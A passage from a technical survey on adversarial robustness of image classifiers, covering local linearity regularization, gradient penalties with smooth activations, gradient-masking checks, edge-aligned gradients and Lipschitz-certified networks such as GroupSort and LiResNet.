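Local linearity regularization (LLR) penalizes both terms. For each image, it takes a few gradient steps to find the perturbation $\delta^*$ at which the linear prediction is worst, and then minimizes

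$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,|\delta^{*\top} \nabla\ell(x)| ,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strengths of the penalties. Because of this search, the method is partway between a gradient penalty and adversarial training. The attack in adversarial training looks for the highest loss, while this search looks for the largest prediction error.

The idea came from an experiment in which adversarial training itself produced masking. Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and attacked them at 8/255. With one or two training steps, the prediction error was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0% under their strongest attack. With four steps, the error was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.9%. Using 16 steps raised accuracy only to 46.1%. Training against a weak attack can apparently make the loss curved enough that the attack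 fails.

Penalizing the prediction error prevented this. With $\mu$ set to zero and only two steps in the search, LLR reached 44.5% robust accuracy, while two-step adversarial training was still at 0%. GradAlign also prevents this collapse in fast adversarial training, by penalizing differences in direction between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) prevents it with a penalty derived from the linear prediction error.

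Penalizing nonlinearity is enough, even though a steep function can be perfectly linear, because the penalty applies to the loss, and cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logits are linear. Take a linear network with two classes, a margin of 2, and an attack that reduces the margin by 1. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31, while the linear estimate from the gradient is 0.25. If the logits are four times as steep and the margin still starts at 2, the same attack reduces the margin to −2 and the image is misclassified. The loss rises to 2.13 while the linear estimate is only 0.60, so the error grows from 0.07 to 1.52. Steep logits therefore make the linear estimate much less accurate unless the margin is also large.

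Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this for the squared error and the cross-entropy loss. Their result bounds the slope term by the prediction error plus the error of the quadratic approximation based on the Gauss-Newton matrix. This may also explain why CURE works without penalizing the slope. Keeping the slope term still improved results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for Wide ResNets that Qin and colleagues trained. The weak attack takes 20 gradient-sign steps, and the strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

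| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| Curvature regularization | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training looks best under the weak attack but loses eight points under the strongest one. LLR loses three and ends up ahead. Curvature regularization also loses only three, which supports the earlier finding that it doesn't mask gradients, but it remains the least robust of the four. A curvature-regularized network that the method's inventors had published did worse, at 37.57%. TRADES loses just over two points without explicitly penalizing nonlinearity, so linearity isn't the only way to get consistent results.

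On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a 152-layer residual network to resist perturbations of up to 4/255, using two search steps for LLR and 30 for adversarial training. LLR reached 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. It took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, while adversarial training took 36. They tested only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have had to target a thousand classes. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR, so leaving it out probably didn't favor their method.

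At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLR lost its advantage over adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, because the altered images visibly contained parts of other objects.

### How far image networks stay linear

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far from an image the Jacobian stays accurate in modern image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They move the image in a given direction until the actual change in its features differs from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%, either in average squared length or in direction. They call this distance the departure scale and report it in gray levels, where one gray level means that each pixel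 value typically changes by one brightness step out of 255.

Across seven encoders tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, the median departure scale in random directions ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, to 0.31 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. In six of the seven encoders, the median is smaller than the error from rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels. Loosening the tolerance to 50% raised the medians only to between 0.17 and 1.23 gray levels. By comparison, a budget of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change by up to eight levels.

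Past the departure scale, the Jacobian can underestimate or overestimate how far the features move. In random directions, they at first move farther than it predicts, by a factor of up to 2.8 in CLIP. In the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, they move much less than predicted, only 2% to 18% as far at a little over one gray level. The Jacobian's spectral norm therefore greatly overstates how far an attacker can push the features in that direction.

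An attacker can still use a gradient despite a departure of 10%. On four ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's first step was longer than the departure scale for 77% to 90% of the images, but it still moved the difference between the two class scores by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. That step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, though a few more steps usually changed the rest.

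Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured networks after adversarial training. For a ResNet-50, training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 doubled the departure scale from 0.23 to 0.46 gray levels, but the scale was 0.38 at 4/255 and only 0.09 at 8/255. For two other architectures, training at 4/255 about tripled the departure scale, which still stayed below one gray level. Training with L2 budgets left the departure scale between 0.20 and 0.23 at every strength.

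These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that strong adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear across a budget of eight levels, because the two measurements differ. Qin and colleagues report the prediction error in units of the loss, so it shrinks when the whole function becomes flatter. Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the error with the prediction, which also shrinks. Szymkowiak's group also measures features, mostly in random directions, while Qin's group measures the loss in the worst direction it can find. A network can therefore become safer in absolute terms while its gradient still predicts the function poorly farther away.

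None of their encoders had a gradient or curvature penalty, but the L2 results show that the gradient can shrink much more than the function changes over a finite distance. At the largest budget, the Jacobian's predicted change in a random direction was about 41 times smaller than after ordinary training. But the actual change was up to about 26 times as long as predicted, compared with up to 1.6 times after ordinary training. These figures imply that the steepest average change over a finite distance in random directions shrank only by a factor of two to three.

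## Why gradient penalties work better with smooth activation functions

A gradient penalty protects a network much better if the network's activation functions have no kinks. An activation function is the nonlinear step that a unit applies to its weighted sum $z$. ReLU, the most common one in the networks described so far, has a kink at $z = 0$, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU replaces the jump with a gradual bend:

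$$\operatorname{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$. SiLU multiplies $z$ by its sigmoid instead and has nearly the same shape.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a network with smooth activations on ImageNet, using a gradient penalty and only unaltered images. Its robust accuracy came within five percentage points of the accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

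### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Their objective is double backpropagation with an L1 norm:

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\, J(x,y) + \lambda_{\text{GN}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\big\|_1,$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\epsilon$ is the attack budget of 4/255 and $\sigma = 0.225$ is the standard deviation by which the software divides pixel values before they enter the network. After this division, a change of 4/255 becomes a change of about 0.07. If both weights were 1, the objective would be the first-order estimate of the loss under the worst L-infinity attack within the budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used $\lambda_{\text{CE}} = 0.8$ and $\lambda_{\text{GN}} = 1.2$, which makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to the loss, as if the budget were 6/255.

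The network was Swin-B, the base-size version of an image transformer. Training started from a model that already classified ImageNet well and ran for 100 passes through the data, which took about a week on eight graphics cards. The comparison model was the same network trained on three-step PGD images with a leading adversarial training recipe. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

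| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Against attacks of size 4/255, the gradient penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy almost vanishes at 1/255, but the adversarial training used attacks of size 4/255, and training on smaller ones might have widened the gap at 1/255.

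Training with the gradient penalty used about 63% as much compute as adversarial training. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training. The penalty needs five network passes for every eight in adversarial training, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass.

A stronger penalty narrows the gap a little. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the penalized network for another 30 passes with different weights on the ordinary loss and the penalty, which always added up to 2. The best robust accuracy, 52.48%, came from weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Robust accuracy rose by less than one point, even though the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss rose by more than half.

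### The same network with and without kinks

To find out why earlier penalties had done so much worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU. This reduced its accuracy to zero, so they retrained it for three epochs and, for a fair comparison, did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, keeping the batch normalization statistics fixed to isolate the effect of the activation function.

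| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. With either of the two smooth functions tested, the penalty came within three points of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

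### What a kink does to the update

Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, and a kink in the activation function makes that derivative misleading. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, adds a bias to get $z$, and applies ReLU. If $z$ is 0.05 at a training image, the unit's slope with respect to its input is 2, as it is for any positive $z$, so the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero. Yet lowering the bias by 0.1 would turn the unit off and reduce the slope to zero. If $z$ is $-0.05$, the slope and its derivative are both zero, even though raising the bias by 0.1 would increase the slope to 2.

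With GELU, the slope at $z = 0.05$ is 1.08, and the slope's derivative with respect to the bias is 1.59. Lowering the bias by 0.1 should therefore reduce the slope by 0.16, which is almost exactly what happens.

A ReLU network can still lower the penalty by shrinking its weights or becoming more confident. But the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights omits the effect of units that the update will switch on or off, and a deep network has many units near their kinks. Adversarial training is less affected because it uses the input gradient only to find an attack, then holds the attacked image fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights as usual.

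In the experiment, the activation function made a large difference under this training recipe. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that this is because the gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, so Taylor's theorem need not hold for the penalty and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to lower it. This explanation is their interpretation, and they didn't measure how well the updates predicted changes in the penalty.

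The ReLU network's clean accuracy collapsed, which fits their explanation and suggests that the optimizer couldn't satisfy both parts of the objective. If training had only flattened the loss at the images and left it steep nearby, clean accuracy would have stayed high.

However, the comparison used only one penalty strength, so it doesn't show that gradient penalties are useless with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman had trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a gradient penalty and lost little clean accuracy. Their penalty may have been weaker. They also used a finite difference, which compares the loss at two points, so a unit that switches on or off between those points affects the update.

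Smooth activations have also been tested in adversarial training, where their benefit varies. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a much larger improvement than the one-point gain above. Replacing ReLU raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 33% to at least 38.7%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The paper attributes this to better gradients, which produce both stronger attacks during training and better weight updates. By contrast, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that ReLU did better than smooth functions in most cases under basic adversarial training. The result depended on weight decay, and smooth functions, particularly SiLU, helped with more advanced training methods. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites evidence that SiLU also reduces the sudden collapse that can occur in fast adversarial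 training.

### Getting the training started

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even with smooth activations if the optimizer wasn't adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. An adaptive optimizer such as Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, which helps when those gradients change abruptly.

Input gradients change a great deal at the start of training. In an ordinary Swin-B, their L1 norm averages 3,892, compared with 37 after adversarial training. At full strength, the penalty would begin at 70 or more, while the cross-entropy loss of such an accurate network is roughly 1. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five passes through the training data and began with a learning rate of 0.00001. They suggest that earlier attempts may have failed partly because they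 lacked these precautions.

### Checks for gradient masking

A small gradient can also be a sign of gradient masking. On an ordinary ResNet-50, ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and the gradient's L1 norm averaged only 0.03 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack nevertheless fooled the network on every image.

The penalized Swin-B passed a series of checks:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success by only 0.02 percentage points.
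- A larger version of AutoAttack, with additional attacks and loss functions, gained 0.08 points at more than five times the cost.
- PGD images made for the adversarially trained network left the penalized one with 63.59% accuracy, while those made from its own gradients left it with 54%. The network's own gradients were therefore more useful to an attacker than a substitute's.
- Accuracy fell smoothly toward zero as the budget grew.

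Training on single-step FGSM images, which is equivalent to the gradient penalty to first order, ended in gradient masking. After 57 passes through the training data, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before its robustness collapsed, it was already slightly less robust than the penalized network, which never collapsed.

Other researchers have since attacked the published networks and obtained similar figures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured 53.1% robust accuracy for the penalized Swin-B on a sample of 1,000 images, and 55.5% for a larger version, Swin-L. These tests confirm the original measurements, but they don't show that a new training run would produce an equally robust network.

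### Present ImageNet figures

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists both penalized networks in its table of ImageNet models, next to adversarially trained networks of the same design. MIMIR, the most robust model in the table, combines adversarial training with learning to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Adversarial, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
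| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |

The penalty is thus about six points behind the best result. It trails ordinary adversarial training by 4.6 points in the base model and 5.7 in the large one, though its clean accuracy is higher in both. It lowered the clean accuracy of Swin-B by 6.4 points, which is fairly normal for a robust model. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture.

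Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 makes the penalty look better than it is. They used 18-layer residual networks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, while their adversarially trained network reached 69.81% and 42.05%. But RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network of the same type from 2020 with 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, both higher than the penalized network's.

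### Farther from the image

The penalty also reduced the curvature of the loss, although it doesn't include a curvature term. On unaltered images, the largest curvature in any direction averaged about a million in the ordinary Swin-B, 0.79 in the penalized one and 0.75 in the adversarially trained one. A few extreme images account for most of the ordinary network's average. The two robust networks have almost the same slope and curvature.

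These measurements describe only the immediate surroundings of an image. In the penalized network, the curvature averaged 2.15 times the length of the gradient. At that ratio, the curvature term in the earlier bound on how much an attack can raise the loss would overtake the gradient term at a distance of about 0.9. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it much farther than that, by about 6.

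Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step toward their attacked versions. Very close to the original image, the penalized network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one, but its curvature and then its gradient grew faster along the way, and its loss ended up higher. They also took pairs of random perturbations within the budget and compared the loss at points between them with a straight-line estimate. The average squared error was 0.0036 in the ordinary network, 0.000019 in the penalized one and 0.000008 in the adversarially trained one. They suggest that the penalized network overfits to clean images, meaning that its loss is as flat there as an adversarially trained network's but less flat elsewhere.

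This fits the results at larger perturbation budgets. Under 100-step PGD, the accuracy gap between the penalized and adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew, but it stayed below ten percentage points up to 32/255. The penalized network's accuracy stayed above roughly 10%, or 100 times chance level, for budgets below 12/255.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found a clearer weakness. They searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget. At 4/255, a penalized network had 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 45.3% for an adversarially trained convolutional network, but at larger budgets the adversarially trained network did better. Averaged over all budgets, the two were almost equal.

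The penalized network also did badly against L2 attacks. At an L2 budget of 3, its accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 27.4% for an adversarially trained network with nearly the same L-infinity robustness. AutoAttack had measured the penalized network's accuracy at 20.3%, overestimating it by almost five points, more than for any other ImageNet model in the test.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that applying the penalty to altered images helped only slightly. Ten more training passes with random noise added to the images raised the penalized Swin-B's robust accuracy to 52.04%. One pass with the penalty applied to attacked images raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

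### Edge regularization

The two robust networks also tended to have larger gradients at edges, while the ordinary Swin-B tended to have larger ones in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The correlation between the logarithms of edge strength and gradient size was about −0.45 in the ordinary Swin-B and about +0.56 in both robust networks.

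To test whether this pattern helps produce robustness, they trained a network to match it without penalizing the gradient's size. For each image, they picked a class at random, favoring likely classes, and computed the gradient of that class's logit. The training term rewards high cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge map. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so multiplying the gradient by ten doesn't change it.

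The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about three fifths of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image directly cause robustness. They hope the result might lead to an architecture that relies on edges by design and is robust even after ordinary training.

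Their failed variants suggest that a gradient that looks like the image is not enough for robustness. When they compared the edge map with the absolute values of the gradient, training matched the two, but the network wasn't robust. The gradient had the right size at the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The successful version prevents this because the edge map has no negative values, so a gradient that keeps changing sign can't align with it. Another failed variant, which used the gradient of the loss, made no progress in 27 passes.

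A network could also improve its alignment without changing any prediction, by adding to all its logits a shared function whose gradient is large at edges. Training clearly did more than that, since robust accuracy rose from zero to 35%, but it may also have reduced the size of the gradient differences between classes as a side effect. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of alignment itself.

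Later work supports the association between edges and robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranked groups of models by how well the edges in their input gradients matched the edges in the images, using one gradient per image and no attacks. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, this ranking agreed with the attack-based ranking on 83.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell substantially when the researchers scrambled the positions of the gradient values without changing the values. This is a correlation between trained models, and Wang and colleagues say that a general theoretical link remains to be found.

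*DeepDefense* (2025) also constrains the gradient's direction, but aligns it with the image instead of the edges. To first order, a perturbation at right angles to the image then has little effect on the loss, but one that brightens or darkens the whole image can still change the loss.

Gradients also differ in how many pixels they involve. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that adversarial training left more gradient values close to zero than the penalty did, almost entirely in the green color channel. Doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. In a small two-class experiment on CIFAR images, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that a penalty on the function's total variation increased robustness and made gradients sparser, as adversarial training did. Sparsity, measured on a scale where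 higher values mean that fewer pixels matter, rose from 0.12 to 0.22 with the penalty and to 0.20 with adversarial training. Weight decay did not change it.

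## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant

Parseval training pulls each weight matrix toward a Lipschitz constant of 1 but does not guarantee that it reaches it. Researchers have since built layers whose constant is at most 1 for every setting of their parameters, so a network made of these layers also has a constant of at most 1. Given this bound, the margin on an image is enough to prove that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter its label.

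### From a margin to a certified distance

The proof uses the same bound as Lipschitz-margin training. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in the L2 norm, a change $\delta$ to the image can close the gap between two of them by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The factor $\sqrt2$ arises because two logits that each move by $t$ in opposite directions form a change of length $\sqrt2\,t$ but close their gap by $2t$. As long as the label's lead over every rival is larger than this, the label stays the same, so no change shorter than

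$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter it. This distance is the image's certificate.

Suppose a network with $L = 1$ gives three classes the logits 1.2, 0.7 and −0.4. The margin is 0.5 and the certificate is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. Papers on certification usually report L2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. No perturbation within the first two budgets can change the network's prediction. At the third, the margin could shrink by as much as 0.6, so the certificate no longer applies, although there may be no adversarial example at that distance.

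*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is certified against perturbations up to about 0.24, although its margin is only about 0.34.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate covering the whole perturbation budget. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack.

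Enforcing a constraint only at sampled points during training does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalize the network wherever its output changes by more than a chosen constant times the change in the input. With a classifier that compares each image with learned prototypes, this method kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained networks essentially collapsed. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical because random samples can miss the places where the output changes fastest.

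### The objection from the absolute value

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that the looseness of the layer-by-layer bound severely limits ReLU networks. They first showed that a small Lipschitz constant does not itself rule out accurate and robust classification. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the L2 norm. Some function with a suitably small constant therefore labels all of these images correctly and keeps their labels fixed up to half that distance. The function in the proof memorizes the images and would probably do badly on new ones.

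ReLU networks are more restricted in what they can compute under a given product bound. The two-layer ReLU network for $|x|$ has a product bound of 2, twice its true constant, and Huster and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for $|x|$ has a smaller one when the layers are measured in the L-infinity norm. They follow the function along a straight line through the input space and add the total change in its slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends.

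The line $x$ has a constant slope of 1, so its sum is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. Applying a ReLU can't increase the sum. For example, the slope of $\max(0, x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so its sum is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. Adding functions with weights multiplies the largest possible sum by at most the total of the weights' absolute values. The sum for a network with a product bound of $k$ is therefore at most $2k$. The slope of $|x|$ rises from −1 to 1, so its sum is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$, and any network that computes it must have a product bound of at least 2.

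The bound is looser for functions with more bends. A zigzag with five corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a sum of $10 + 2 = 12$, so its bound is at least 6. A certificate based on that bound covers at most a sixth of the distance that the true Lipschitz constant, 1, would guarantee. No finite bound is enough to approximate a sine wave arbitrarily well along its whole length.

Huster and colleagues extend the result to the L2 norm by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its L-infinity norm. This is wrong, because the column with two entries of 1 in their example has an L-infinity norm of 1 and a spectral norm of 1.41. The conclusion about the absolute value still holds for the L2 norm, but it needs a different proof.

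The experiments on MNIST fit the theory. Penalizing the product bound of a network with 500 hidden units increased the certified distances at first, but stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped increasing those distances. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the networks could not fit the data under the constraint. Adding more layers helped only slightly.

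### Sorting instead of cutting off

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) traced the problem to the activation function. The input gradient is computed by passing a gradient backward through the layers, and a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can shorten that gradient but never lengthen it. To reach a slope of 1 at the input, every layer must therefore preserve the gradient's full length. A ReLU sets the gradient to zero for each inactive unit, so it preserves the length only if every unit that receives a nonzero gradient is active, and then the network is linear. The paper proved this for weight matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1 and any activation function that acts on each unit separately and never decreases. This supplies the missing proof for the absolute value in the L2 norm.

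Their solution, GroupSort, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, replaces each pair by its larger and its smaller value. It can compute the absolute value with a tight bound:

1. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x/\sqrt2,\; -x/\sqrt2)$.
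2. MaxMin sorts the pair into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\; -|x|/\sqrt2)$.
3. The last layer multiplies the first value by $1/\sqrt2$ and the second by $-1/\sqrt2$ and adds the results, which gives $|x|$.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1, exactly the true constant.

The difference also appears in training. Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to fit cones in 128 to 512 dimensions, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect fit. ReLU networks scored between 0.46 and 0.60, MaxMin networks between 0.72 and 0.95, and networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00. On MNIST, with slopes limited to 10, the sorting network's steepest slope was close to the limit, while the ReLU network's was nearer 8. The ReLU network also had more active units, which helped keep its gradient from shrinking, but up to a tenth of its units were active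 for every image and so acted linearly.

In a separate test with L-infinity constraints on MNIST, MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. The paper's formula for the certificate requires a margin above $L\epsilon/2$, but the correct threshold is $2L\epsilon$, because each of the two logits can move by $L\epsilon$. If the paper's certified results rely on the printed formula, they overstate the guaranteed robustness.

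Anil and colleagues also proved that sorting networks with weights limited in the L-infinity norm can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. They left open whether this also holds for the spectral norm.

A later result shows that ReLU is not the problem by itself. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any such function with a single output on a bounded region. The layers have to combine the input and the ReLU in a particular way. One such layer, which Brau and colleagues describe, computes

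$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\, W^\top \max(0,\, Wx + b).$$

With a single input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$. Bounding the two terms separately would give a Lipschitz constant of $1 + 2 = 3$. Bounding them together gives 1, because the layer's Jacobian is symmetric and all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. This doesn't conflict with Huster and colleagues' theorem, which covers only plain chains of layers bounded by multiplying the layers' norms.

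### An exactly orthogonal layer

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, which makes it a natural choice for the linear part of a layer. Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, so one solution is to train a different, unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and compute the weights from it:

1. Subtract the transpose to get $A = \theta - \theta^\top$. Such a matrix is called skew-symmetric, because transposing it only reverses its sign.
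2. Compute the matrix exponential $W = I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \tfrac16 A^3 + \cdots$.
3. Use $W$ as the layer's weight matrix, and backpropagate through both steps to update $\theta$.

The result is orthogonal for every $\theta$. Transposing $W$ replaces $A$ by $-A$, and the exponential of $-A$ is the inverse of the exponential of $A$, so $W^\top W = I$. For example,

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.878 & -0.479 \\ 0.479 & 0.878 \end{pmatrix}.$$

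This $W$ rotates its input by half a radian. A gradient step on $\theta$ changes the angle but can't make the matrix stretch anything. After training, one can compute $W$ once and store it, so the layer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

In practice, the series has to stop somewhere. With only the first three terms, the matrix in the example stretches vectors by a factor of 1.008. Over 32 such layers, this could multiply a change by 1.28, so a valid certificate needs enough terms or a bound on the remaining error.

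Parseval's correction aims at the same set of matrices but moves toward it very slowly. Anil and colleagues point out that if its strength $\beta$ were 0.5 instead of 0.0003, each correction would be one step of a standard orthogonalization algorithm by Björck and Bowie. A singular value $s$ would become $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, so four steps would take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. At Parseval's setting, four steps take it from 0.5 to 0.50045. (The faster version requires scaling the matrix first, since large singular values would grow.)

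The methods also differ in when they correct the weights. Parseval training does so after each update and uses the resulting matrix as it is. Anil and colleagues run the algorithm inside the forward pass, so the loss is always computed with nearly orthonormal weights. They used two or three steps during most of training and at least 15 at the end, when the constraint had to be tight.

Orthogonality is harder to enforce for convolutions. One method applies the exponential series to the convolution itself, but must repeat the computation for every image. Another converts the image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a small matrix for each frequency, and makes each matrix orthogonal. It often uses the Cayley transform, which replaces the series with a matrix inverse. Luo and colleagues note that this transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with −1 as an eigenvalue.

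Brau and colleagues decline to rank these layers because the best choice depends on memory, computing power, architecture and the distance one wants to certify. They cite a 2024 study by Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert that compared the layers' memory use, speed and certified accuracy and found that layers with a residual connection did better.

### LiResNet and the first ImageNet certificates

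Residual connections had been a problem for certification because the usual bound on a block's Lipschitz constant can be far too high. If a block's convolution computes $-0.5x$, the block outputs $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, so its Lipschitz constant is $0.5$, but the usual bound is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, removed the activation function from inside the residual block. Their network, LiResNet, places MaxMin activations between blocks of the form $x + \text{Conv}(x)$. Adding $x$ is equivalent to adding 1 to the central filter weight that connects each channel to itself. The block is therefore a single convolution, and the power method can estimate its norm closely.

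LiResNet computes a Lipschitz bound from its current weights and includes it in the loss, as Lipschitz-margin training does, rather than fixing every layer's constant at 1. The previous version of this loss pushed away only the strongest rival class for each image. With many classes, the strongest rival keeps changing. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues therefore raise the logits of all rival classes. The distance they require for each image grows with the distance the network can already certify, up to the target, so training first focuses on classifying images correctly.

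The new block let LiResNet gain accuracy from added depth. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18, while conventional residual networks stayed near 60%. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12 and couldn't be trained with 18.

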